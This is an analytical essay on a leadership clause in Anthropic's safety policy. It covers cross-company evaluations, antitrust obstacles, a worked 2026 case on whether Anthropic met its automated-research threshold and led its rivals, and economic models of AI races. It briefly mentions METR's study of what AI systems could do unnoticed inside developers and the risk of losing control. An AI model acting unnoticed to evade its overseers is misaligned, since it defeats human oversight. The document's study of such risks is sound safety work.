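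In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests for bad behavior, such as deception and cooperation with misuse, on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI cautioned that differences in access and in familiarity with the models made exact comparisons difficult. The exercise showed that two close competitors can agree on terms for testing and publish unflattering results about each other. But neither gave the other access to its unreleased models, and neither was trying to find out who was ahead.

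METR has come closest to being a single evaluator with access to several companies. METR (2025) planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company, then combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a study METR has since carried out with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The study examined what AI systems could do unnoticed inside those companies, but METR now has working relationships with four developers, so measuring their relative positions would be a smaller step for it than for an organization with no such relationships.

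To compare the companies, METR would need their permission to use evidence from one to draw conclusions about another, which an agreement written for a safety review might forbid. Chinese developers would still be missing, so METR would have to estimate their position from their released models.

### Trade secrets and antitrust law

An organization holding the results of four frontier developers would be an attractive target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and that in May they had probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. Neutral parties can reduce this danger by leaving the evidence on each company's own computers and taking only the few figures they need.

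Evaluators can also carry secrets between companies. One who learns why company A's training works so well will still know it when she evaluates company B. Two measures would help: using separate teams for each company, linked by a small group that sees only final scores, and banning evaluators from working for a rival for some time afterward. Both would make evaluators more expensive and harder to recruit.

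Competition law is another obstacle. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among leading developers to delay their models would restrict what customers can buy. A safety motive might not make the pact legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous and left that judgment to Congress. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination on pacing are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

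Merely comparing models is less risky, because courts weigh the benefits of an exchange of information against its harm to competition. Until 2023, US antitrust agencies had guidance, originally written for health care, describing exchanges of price and wage data that they would normally not challenge. A third party had to run the exchange, the data had to be over three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute, with none accounting for more than a quarter of any statistic. The published figures could not reveal who had supplied what. A comparison of three or four named developers, using current results, would have failed most of these conditions. It could still be legal, because test scores are less central to antitrust law than prices, and companies routinely publish them.

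The antitrust risk depends more on what the developers do with the result. A company that delays under a policy it adopted alone faces much less risk than four companies that agree in advance that whoever comes first will stop. To reduce the risk, developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge their plan. They could also ask Congress for an exemption like the one it granted in 2015 to companies that share information about cyberattacks. Another model is the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they follow certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements. An exemption for joint testing alone would be narrower, and probably easier to defend, than one that also let competitors agree on how fast to develop AI.

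Publishing the ranking could also speed up the race the delay is meant to slow. A developer that learns it is only two weeks behind may hurry, and in some models of technology races, competitors take more risks when they know one another's positions. The neutral party could tell only the developer whose duty is in question, its board and a regulator, and publish the details a year later. But the public can't hold a company to a duty without knowing that it applies. If the neutral party announces that the duty applies, every rival will learn that the leader is well ahead and about to pause.

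## A worked case: Anthropic in autumn 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met its automated-research threshold. For the first time, the leadership clause might have required the company to delay its work. Anthropic did not state in that passage whether it was also in the lead. Nobody appears to have answered that question publicly by early December, so anyone checking has to assess the clause's two conditions using what Anthropic, its evaluators and its rivals have published.

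### From "less than 2" to "met"

Anthropic changed its assessment in about three months. Zinner compared the three versions of the prospectus. Brinsa quotes the private version of the August Risk Report, which METR had read.

| Date (2026) | Document | Position on the doubling of progress |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public Risk Report, covering the period to July 15 | Leading indicators point to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
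| August | Private version of the same report | The central estimate is just under 2, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| October 26 | Prospectus | Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration before |
| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | The private figures imply a factor of 1.97 |
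| November 9 | System card (safety documentation) for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall pace |

SiliconANGLE noted at the time that even in the public August report, Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before. In the private version, the company thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which is a fair reason for writing "less than 2". But nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view,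 according to Zinner.

The last two entries in the table can both be true, as Zinner points out, though they appear to contradict each other. Anthropic denied on one day that its newest released model had met the threshold and announced the next day that the company had. The first statement concerns a single model, and the second concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go. This is awkward for the leadership clause, which depends on whether Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a particular kind of *model*, because Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming a model that met it.

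### Had Anthropic met the first condition?

A model crosses the threshold if it can replace Anthropic's researchers, but the company wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to that. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an unreleased "Model 2" that scored above the earlier Mythos 5 on this measure in August. Scoring higher is still far from being able to replace a research staff, so the case depends on acceleration.

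METR's October assessment is the best outside evidence on that. Its main analysis uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models improved about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Most of the METR team still settled on a factor of about two, relying partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

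Unreleased models make a large difference to this estimate. Adding the most recent ones raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. The internal models continue the steeper line, so it is hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument.

The size of the increase also depends on the baseline. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR compared that pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy's own baseline is harder to beat because it includes the fastest pace Anthropic ever sustained without much help from AI. The company had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. The figure is lower when other companies' models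 are included, which would fit that explanation, since Anthropic may have been catching up as well as speeding up.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was writing for herself, and she had not seen the unredacted assessment. To test whether a doubling is believable, she works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working to produce one:

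1. If training computation grows no faster than before, the efficiency of the methods has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In her simple model the two matter equally, so quadrupling labor alone only doubles the rate of discovery. The increase in labor must therefore be the square of two to three, or about four to nine times.
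3. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, she guesses, they need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI.

In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12. The match with Cotra's figure is encouraging but weak, because METR regards the poll as very loose evidence and Cotra says her own figure could be substantially too high or too low. She has also shown that what the staff report about their own work is consistent with a doubled pace. An employee who feels 12 times as productive could still be waiting just as long for training runs.

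Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make the best argument on the other side in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, though they are not complacent about the pace. They start from METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and calculate that AI alone was speeding Anthropic up by a factor of about 1.7. Setting the old pace at 1 and the present pace at 2 gives the same figure. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 without it, and 2 ÷ 1.2 is about 1.7.

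That would fall short of the policy's requirement that Anthropic progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. If AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, the company would have to reach about 2.7 times its old pace, because it would be progressing at 1.33 times the old pace even without AI. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as high as 3 or as low as 1.3, so the observed data are not enough to determine whether Anthropic met the requirement in October.

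But the policy lets Anthropic meet the threshold by *expecting* a doubling, and the two sides' expectations are close. Lifland and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. A company with this evidence could honestly expect its pace to double, even if it had not yet seen a doubling. Waiting for proof would also be risky, because the research behind a model is finished long before its test scores can show a new trend.

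The remaining question is whether a highly capable model was imminent. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. If the first of them was a year away, the company could have met its threshold without being about to develop a highly capable model. Like any company issuing a prospectus, it also had a legal motive to disclose the risk early. But Anthropic wrote on November 2 that it might meet the threshold imminently, and eight days later that it had met it, so it would be strange to treat the resulting models as remote. The first condition probably held, though the missing date is the main reason to doubt it.

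### Was there clear evidence that no rival was close?

The first rival to examine is OpenAI, which has published a good deal about automating its research. In September it announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, estimates that when OpenAI's agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% of them, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models.

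The overall odds of success rose almost threefold in seven months. If that continued, the agents would succeed on 90% of such tasks in early 2028, which matches OpenAI's own target. Someone arguing that Anthropic had a clear lead could therefore point out that its closest rival expects to need more than a year.

That argument has a serious flaw. A target for an automated researcher is about AI replacing researchers, and Anthropic had not crossed the threshold that way either. Anthropic crossed it by expecting its pace to double, and OpenAI could do the same long before its agents could replace anybody. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen steeply since February, which is evidence that something there has sped up, although people disagree about how much of it is due to AI. Staff accounts of unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones also covered both companies.

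A checker has to hold Anthropic and its rivals to the same standard. If Anthropic counts as having a highly capable model on the way because it expects to have one, a rival with similar expectations must count too. A generous reading of "expect" therefore makes the first condition easier to satisfy but the second harder.

Much less is public about automated research at Google. Google probably had more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025, and its strongest models are missing from some of the most useful independent comparisons. Kinniment and colleagues tested only public models on tasks relevant to AI research, so their results show only the minimum that a rival's internal models can do.

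Meta and SpaceXAI had less computing power than Anthropic, and the Chinese developers were probably nine to 11 months behind, measured by completion date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes Amodei as arguing that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic could hardly make that argument to Congress and then cite Chinese laboratories as the reason it had no lead. But a Chinese developer could be ruled out with confidence only if it were very far behind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers the American lead far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks safety requires.

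In the estimates below, "soon" means within six months. The estimates are judgments based on this evidence, and the gap between the columns is wide because so little of the evidence comes from inside the companies.

| Rival | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 35% | 65% |
| Google | 25% | 50% |
| All others combined | 10% | 25% |
| **Chance that none gets there soon** | **44%** | **13%** |

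The bottom row assumes that the rivals' chances of success are independent. If rivals tend to succeed together, the chance that none succeeds is higher, but it cannot exceed the chance that OpenAI fails, which is 65% in the first column and 35% in the second. A fair range is therefore about 15% to 45%, or somewhat higher if shared methods drive everyone's progress.

No estimate in that range is "clear evidence" that Anthropic was alone. If the phrase requires 90% confidence, OpenAI's chance would have to be below 10% even if it were Anthropic's only competitor. Shortening "soon" to two months doesn't change this, because chances of 15% for OpenAI, 10% for Google and 3% for the others would still leave only a 74% chance that Anthropic was alone.

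The evidence was so poor that the outcome depended on the burden of proof. Under the clause as Anthropic wrote it, the duty to delay most likely did not apply. With the burden reversed, it would have applied, because no outsider could be 90% sure that a rival was close, though the higher estimates fall only just short of 90%. If the test were whether it was more likely than not that no rival was close, Anthropic would probably have escaped the duty, but an argument about how strongly its rivals' progress was correlated might have changed that result.

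This conclusion doesn't depend much on the dispute about the first condition. Even if METR had shown beyond doubt that Anthropic's pace had doubled, the clause would have imposed no obligation without evidence about OpenAI and Google.

### What Anthropic, its Trust and its critics said

Anthropic wrote in the November 10 amendment that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, was still assessing the data, and would report further. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had not changed the policy by December 2, and it appears to have made no public statement on whether the leadership clause applied.

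The Long-Term Benefit Trust does not appear to have made one either, although it has the standing to ask. Anthropic writes in its prospectus that the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board's directors. The Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August Risk Report, according to Mowshowitz.

The company's critics have mostly argued about questions other than whether its policy already required a delay. Cotra examined the threshold closely but was not writing about Anthropic's rivals. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and that its standard of safety is "woefully inadequate" anyway. Neither Lifland nor Mowshowitz seems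 to have asked whether the policy already required a delay. They may have thought the answer too obvious to discuss, since few people believe that Anthropic has clear evidence of being alone. Perhaps hardly anyone remembered the clause, which is in an appendix.

Without a ruling, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic decided that the clause didn't apply, had not yet decided, or had never formally considered the question. The practical effect is the same in all three cases, because the clause imposes a duty only when there is clear evidence.

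### What Anthropic did by November 30

Twenty days after the disclosure, Amodei announced several restraints in the second of his essays on pacing. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for models that capable. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. It would also try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to help train later ones.

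Anthropic also delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) instead describes a six-week delay to the release of the latest model, with a further extension possible "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The distinction matters for measuring a lead, because a company that postpones pretraining lets its rivals gain on it, while one that holds back a finished model keeps its technical position and can still use the model in research, subject to its own limits. If progress is running at double the ordinary pace, a company that postpones pretraining by six weeks loses up to three months of ordinary progress, though less if its researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime.

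Amodei described the measures as "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework", meaning his proposals for federal law, and did not present any of them as compliance with the leadership clause. The November steps look like a use of the company's freedom to pause when no scenario applies. They also followed from earlier plans. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on a company roadmap from October 19, a week before the first prospectus. In the roadmap, the company suggested that rules against deploying dangerous models might also need to address the speed of development. The January 15 deadline for the pace framework falls close to Amodei's January review.

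The steps resemble what the clause would have required, but they are not equivalent. While the lead lasted, the clause would have required a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. In November Anthropic instead chose fixed waiting periods and a test of whether the company itself was "satisfied" with its progress. It could resume work in January without making that argument, and doing so would not break any promise.

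The delay does not prove that Anthropic privately believed it had a lead. A company that thought a rival was three weeks behind would take a real risk by postponing a training run for six, but it might accept that risk on principle or expect others to slow down too. OpenAI had already paused some of its own training earlier in the autumn. CyberScoop's account of the essay reports Amodei as suggesting that Anthropic would not stand alone while competitors passed it, and that the pause was meant to push other companies to call for a larger one. This is a reporter's paraphrase, but it suggests that Amodei did not think Anthropic was far ahead.

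### Evidence that would have settled the matter

To check the first condition, someone needed to know only when Anthropic expected to have the models on which it based its determination. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model but could not publish them, so someone outside the company may already know enough to judge whether "imminently" was accurate. Anthropic could have disclosed a range of months without helping a competitor to build anything.

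For the second condition, a checker needed the same material from OpenAI and Google that METR had obtained from Anthropic. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, suggests that companies might cooperate. With a few exceptions stated in the report, none of the four redacted information that mattered to its conclusions. But companies would probably guard the speed of their research more closely, as Anthropic did in October.

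Such access could have shown quickly that the duty did not apply. If OpenAI had reached the same internal determination as Anthropic, one confirmed sentence saying so would have been enough. Showing that the duty did apply would have been far harder. Suppose evaluators had spent months inside both OpenAI and Google and put each company's chance of reaching that point soon at only 5%. The chance that neither would is 0.95², or about 90%, which leaves almost no room for any added chance that Meta, SpaceXAI or a developer in China would.

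Anthropic could also have helped by publishing its own view of its rivals. Its next Risk Report, due by February 2027, has to include that view only if Anthropic uses a comparison with its rivals to justify going ahead.

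## How a condition on the leader changes the race

Developers know about a leadership clause long before it applies to them, so the clause can affect how hard they try to lead, what they disclose and how quickly their rivals follow. Economists and AI researchers have modeled races like this mathematically. The models omit most of the complexity of real companies, but they help explain why a lead makes development safer only in some conditions.

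### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

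A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. How much safety the leader can afford depends on how much the follower would sacrifice to win:

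1. If the leader wins with safety s, the follower's expected value is (1 − e) × s.
2. If the follower wins with safety f, its expected value is f. It is therefore willing to cut its precautions to get ahead, but not below f = (1 − e) × s, because beyond that point it would rather lose.
3. The leader keeps its place if its score is at least as high as the follower's at that limit. Its extra precautions, s − (1 − e) × s, must therefore be no greater than Δ. This simplifies to e × s ≤ Δ.

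The leader takes as many precautions as it can without losing, so:

> leader's safety = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity rises to 1 and the lead stays the same, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

Δ is a team's lead divided by the time it would save by dropping every precaution. If dropping them all would save 10 months, a three-month lead is a Δ of 0.3. If it would save 20 months, the same lead is a Δ of 0.15 and allows half as much safety. We therefore learn little from a lead in months unless we also know how long the safety work takes.

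### Why knowing rivals' positions can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. They drew each capability at random from the range 0 to μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 1.5 | e = 1, μ = 3 | e = 0.5, μ = 0.75 |
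|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Only its own | 50% | 15% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 30% | 52% |

The race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that doesn't know where it stands gives itself an even chance of winning without cutting corners, and cutting them would make a win more dangerous. But developers do know something about their own models, so the practical choice is whether to keep that knowledge private or make it public.

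With private knowledge, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team can win only if the other is weak too. With public knowledge, even a very strong leader cuts corners if it sees a rival close behind. When skill matters a lot, both teams are weak less often than they are close in skill, so public knowledge is more dangerous. When enmity is lower, public knowledge can be safer, because a leader that sees a wide gap can take fewer risks and a follower has less reason to take risks to win.

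Publishing the result of a leadership check could speed up a race. If the checker announces a narrow gap, the duty to delay doesn't apply and the leader also has a new reason to hurry. A wide gap would let the leader do more safety work without falling behind.

Extra competitors usually make matters worse. With five teams instead of two, the 52% in the table's first column rises to 75%, because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer together than two teams racing alone. The number of competitors can also change the effects of other policies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on whether the number of firms is above a critical level.

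### Luck, waiting and shared danger

In the original model, the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If one side's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is:

> chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

The decisiveness of the race, m, measures how strongly a lead in the score affects the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 2, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. Danger usually rises with decisiveness because a lead gained by cutting corners is more likely to win the race. In the main example, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6. Below that, neither side gained much by cutting corners in a close race, and public knowledge had the advantage that weak competitors could see they were far behind.

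The early history of the atomic bomb is one of their examples. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the US government began to spend heavily to speed up the work. Frontier AI is probably more like the later stage, since developers can forecast a good deal about their next models. If so, the warning about public knowledge in close races still applies.

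*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models competitors who learn more about a technology over time and can either use it early, when it is more dangerous, or wait until they understand it better. As a result, safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a developer will use a fast method only if its risk of disaster is below 15%. If the risk is 20%, the developer uses a slower method with a 5% risk. If research then reduces the fast method's risk to 12%, the developer switches to it, and the overall risk rises from 5% to 12%. Further research that reduced the fast method's risk to 3% would make everyone safer than they were with the slower method.

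Economists call this risk compensation. It matters only while competitors hold back from the most dangerous option. If they are already using it, any improvement in its safety is a gain. A leadership clause could have the same problem, because a partial safety advance might let the leader argue that it can resume while the remaining risk is still higher than the risk of waiting.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest to modeling a leadership clause. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

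An equilibrium is a pattern of behavior that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone. If the risk is low, lasting restraint is impossible and both firms race. If the risk is high, constant racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, but a pattern called pacing is. At intermediate risk, both patterns are equilibria. In pacing, the follower always develops at full speed. The leader pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up, unless the leader is already too far ahead of safety research. Once the firms are level, both hold back.

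These models reach different conclusions because they differ about what wins a race and what causes a disaster:

| Model | Who wins | Source of the danger | Can a competitor wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Always the highest score | The winner's lack of precautions | No |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Usually the highest score, with some luck | The winner's lack of precautions, or both sides' in one version | No |
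| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Whoever first uses the technology successfully, even from behind | Using a technology before understanding it | Yes |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Nobody, since profits depend on relative capability throughout | The frontier getting ahead of safety research | Yes |

AI companies sell products throughout the race, and a dangerous internal model can exist for months before anyone declares a winner. Both facts favor Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions. But they also assume that safety research advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, whereas a leadership clause is supposed to make the leader use its delay to improve safety.

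### What the clause adds to these models

As explained earlier, the clause can use up only the surplus, the part of a lead above the threshold. How long that takes depends on how fast the follower closes the gap:

> longest delay = (lead − threshold) ÷ months of lead lost per month of delay

With a five-month lead and a two-month threshold, the leader can delay for three months if it stops completely and the follower advances as expected. The delay lasts a month and a half if the follower advances twice as fast as expected, and six months if it advances half as fast.

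In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the clause would not make the leader any more cautious. The leader already takes precautions that use up its whole lead over the follower, unless it reaches complete safety first. With a five-month lead, it would voluntarily give up all five months, while the clause requires at most three. The leader can do this because it knows exactly how far behind the follower is and needs only the smallest margin to finish first.

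Real companies have reasons to want a margin over their rivals. They earn money from being ahead before the race is over, and they are unsure how close those rivals are. The clause matters to them because it can require them to give up part of a lead they would prefer to keep.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example that roughly matches what a leadership clause requires. The leader starts slightly ahead, holds its capability level constant by doing safety research until its rival catches up, then resumes racing, while the rival races throughout. The leader's expected profit is 0.3396 on the paper's scale, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would expect if it raced from the start, so a purely profit-seeking firm would refuse such a clause.

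The loss is small, though, and Fudenberg and Koh count only profits, not the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. A public that valued the temporary safety could reasonably want the leader to accept the loss. In the same conditions, both firms would do better if they held back together after drawing level, but a leadership clause stops binding the leader at about that point and does not bind its rival.

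### Less reward for leading

A company would normally gain from every month of lead, but the clause may require it to spend every month above the threshold on safety work. If the threshold is two months and each month of lead is worth $1 billion, the clause could reduce the value of a five-month lead from $5 billion to $2 billion, assuming the company has to spend all three extra months on safety work. Under the same assumption, extending the lead to eight months would add nothing.

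A safety commitment that binds only the leader weakens the incentive to get far ahead, but not the incentive to gain the first two months of lead. A developer would still race hard for a lead just below the threshold it expects.

If every developer had the same clause, the effect might be stronger. Losing would matter less because the winner would have to wait, which amounts to lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. With a lead of 0.3, a fall in enmity from 0.8 to 0.5 would raise the leader's safety from 0.375 to 0.6. But Anthropic's rivals have made no such promise. They keep the full reward for leading, and if they fall behind, they can hope Anthropic will wait for them.

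### More reward for hiding a lead

In an ordinary race, a leader may want its rivals to know that it is ahead. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists the reasons economists have given for disclosing progress, including showing strength and persuading risk-averse competitors to drop out. A leadership clause gives a developer a reason to hide its lead, in addition to the ratchet effect described earlier.

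Safety warnings make this more serious because they can also reveal progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning helps others prepare, but it also suggests that the laboratory is advanced, which may lead a rival to speed up. An advanced laboratory has more to lose from this, so it warns less often.

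To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose that a warning is worth 4 to any laboratory and that the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. An advanced laboratory loses 6 when that happens, and a less advanced one loses 2. The effort of preparing a warning, measured on the same scale, is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 12. An advanced laboratory will warn only if that effort is below 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1, which happens about 8% of the time. A less advanced one will warn if it is below 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3, which happens 25% of the time. If both kinds of laboratory find dangers equally often, only a quarter of warnings come from advanced ones.

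Now suppose that a warning could also help show that the advanced laboratory has a significant lead, and that the laboratory would lose another 1 on average from the resulting delay. If the rival behaved as before, the laboratory would never warn. The public would miss the most important warnings, because they concern the most capable models.

Ding opens with Anthropic's announcement in April that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", which suggests that he understood it partly as a claim to be ahead. Public records do not show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence from another case, in which a rumor apparently redirected some of OpenAI's research. OpenAI has reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within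 days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Ding also shows that if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of accidents, its warnings reduce that risk overall, even though they sometimes speed up a rival. If warning would increase the risk, the laboratory would keep quiet, because an accident would hurt it too.

### Whether a follower speeds up or gives up

Patent race theory helps predict what a follower will do. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that even a slight lead can make a follower drop out if the firms can see each other's progress and the follower cannot jump ahead. The leader could match anything the follower did and still finish first, so the follower would waste its money by continuing. If the follower can leapfrog the leader, for example by making progress before the leader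 notices, both firms stay in and compete hard.

Harris and Vickers added luck to models of a race in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). They found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows.

A leadership clause tends to turn a wide gap into a narrow one. A follower that is five months behind might give up if it expected the leader to keep going. If it knows that the leader may have to stop until the gap is two months, it has a better reason to stay in the race. When the leader resumes after a three-month delay, the two firms are closer together, and if Harris and Vickers are right, both will work harder than they would have with the original gap.

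AI developers are unlikely to give up easily, because they have overtaken each other several times, they hide their best models, and second place in a large market can still be very profitable. A developer that is years behind might drop out of the race for the frontier, but the clause is meant for shorter leads.

A follower with dangerous technology may also take greater risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower with little chance of success waits, but one that is fairly capable and badly wants to win uses a risky technology early because it has few other ways to win. If it catches up, it can become more careful. On these assumptions, a leader's pause could make the follower safer by letting it catch up. The simplest model predicts the opposite about close races.

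*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers weak support for the idea that people take more risks when they are behind. In the experiment, 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices increased the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying.

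Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players who were ahead chose it less often. However, the researchers had preregistered other hypotheses, which failed. The effect of position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses, and it depended on what players had just done. A more consistent finding was that an opponent's unsafe choice in one round nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option in the next. If companies behave similarly, a leader's visible restraint might influence a follower more than the size of the gap does. But the players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

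The follower can also adjust its speed in response to the clause. If it wants the leader to spend longer on safety, it can slow down, which makes the surplus last longer. If it wants to overtake, its best strategy is to race while appearing to make no progress. Suppose the leader sees the follower's progress four months late, and the follower is closing the gap by a month every month. When the leader thinks its lead has fallen to two months, the follower is actually two months ahead.

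Fudenberg and Koh find a similar problem when firms can hide their internal models. In their analysis, a firm that breaks a pattern of restraint can develop at full speed until its rival sees the result. If safety research advances at half of full speed and models stay hidden for four months, the firm gains two months of full-speed progress before anyone can respond. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. A clause that depends on public evidence about the follower has the same weakness, which gets worse the longer companies hold models back.

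### Two developers that excuse each other

Suppose developers A and B are one month apart, both are at least ten months ahead of everyone else, and the threshold is a two-month lead. Under a clause like Anthropic's, neither has a duty to delay, because the other is too close. If the two counted as a single leader, their lead would exceed the threshold by at least eight months.

The danger may also be greatest when the race is close. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if dropping every precaution would save ten months and enmity is at its maximum, a developer with a one-month lead chooses a safety level of only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clause requires the most delay from a developer whose lead already allows it to be careful, and requires none from two close rivals who are careless because they fear each other.

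A situation like this may already exist. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) attributes a "race-like dynamic" to a deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic. In the autumn 2026 case, the chance that OpenAI would soon reach the automated-research threshold alone prevented a finding that Anthropic was clearly ahead. Anthropic's second scenario would help only if every rival at that level also had strong safety measures.

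Two developers that are level can still hold back. Each may prefer to stop if it is confident that the other will, but the clause does not provide that confidence. The earlier paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. If each firm takes too long to detect that the other has stopped, both may continue forever, and disaster is then certain in the model. If detection is faster, each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Better monitoring can therefore make an early stop less likely at first, until detection is fast enough for each firm to rely on the other to respond quickly.

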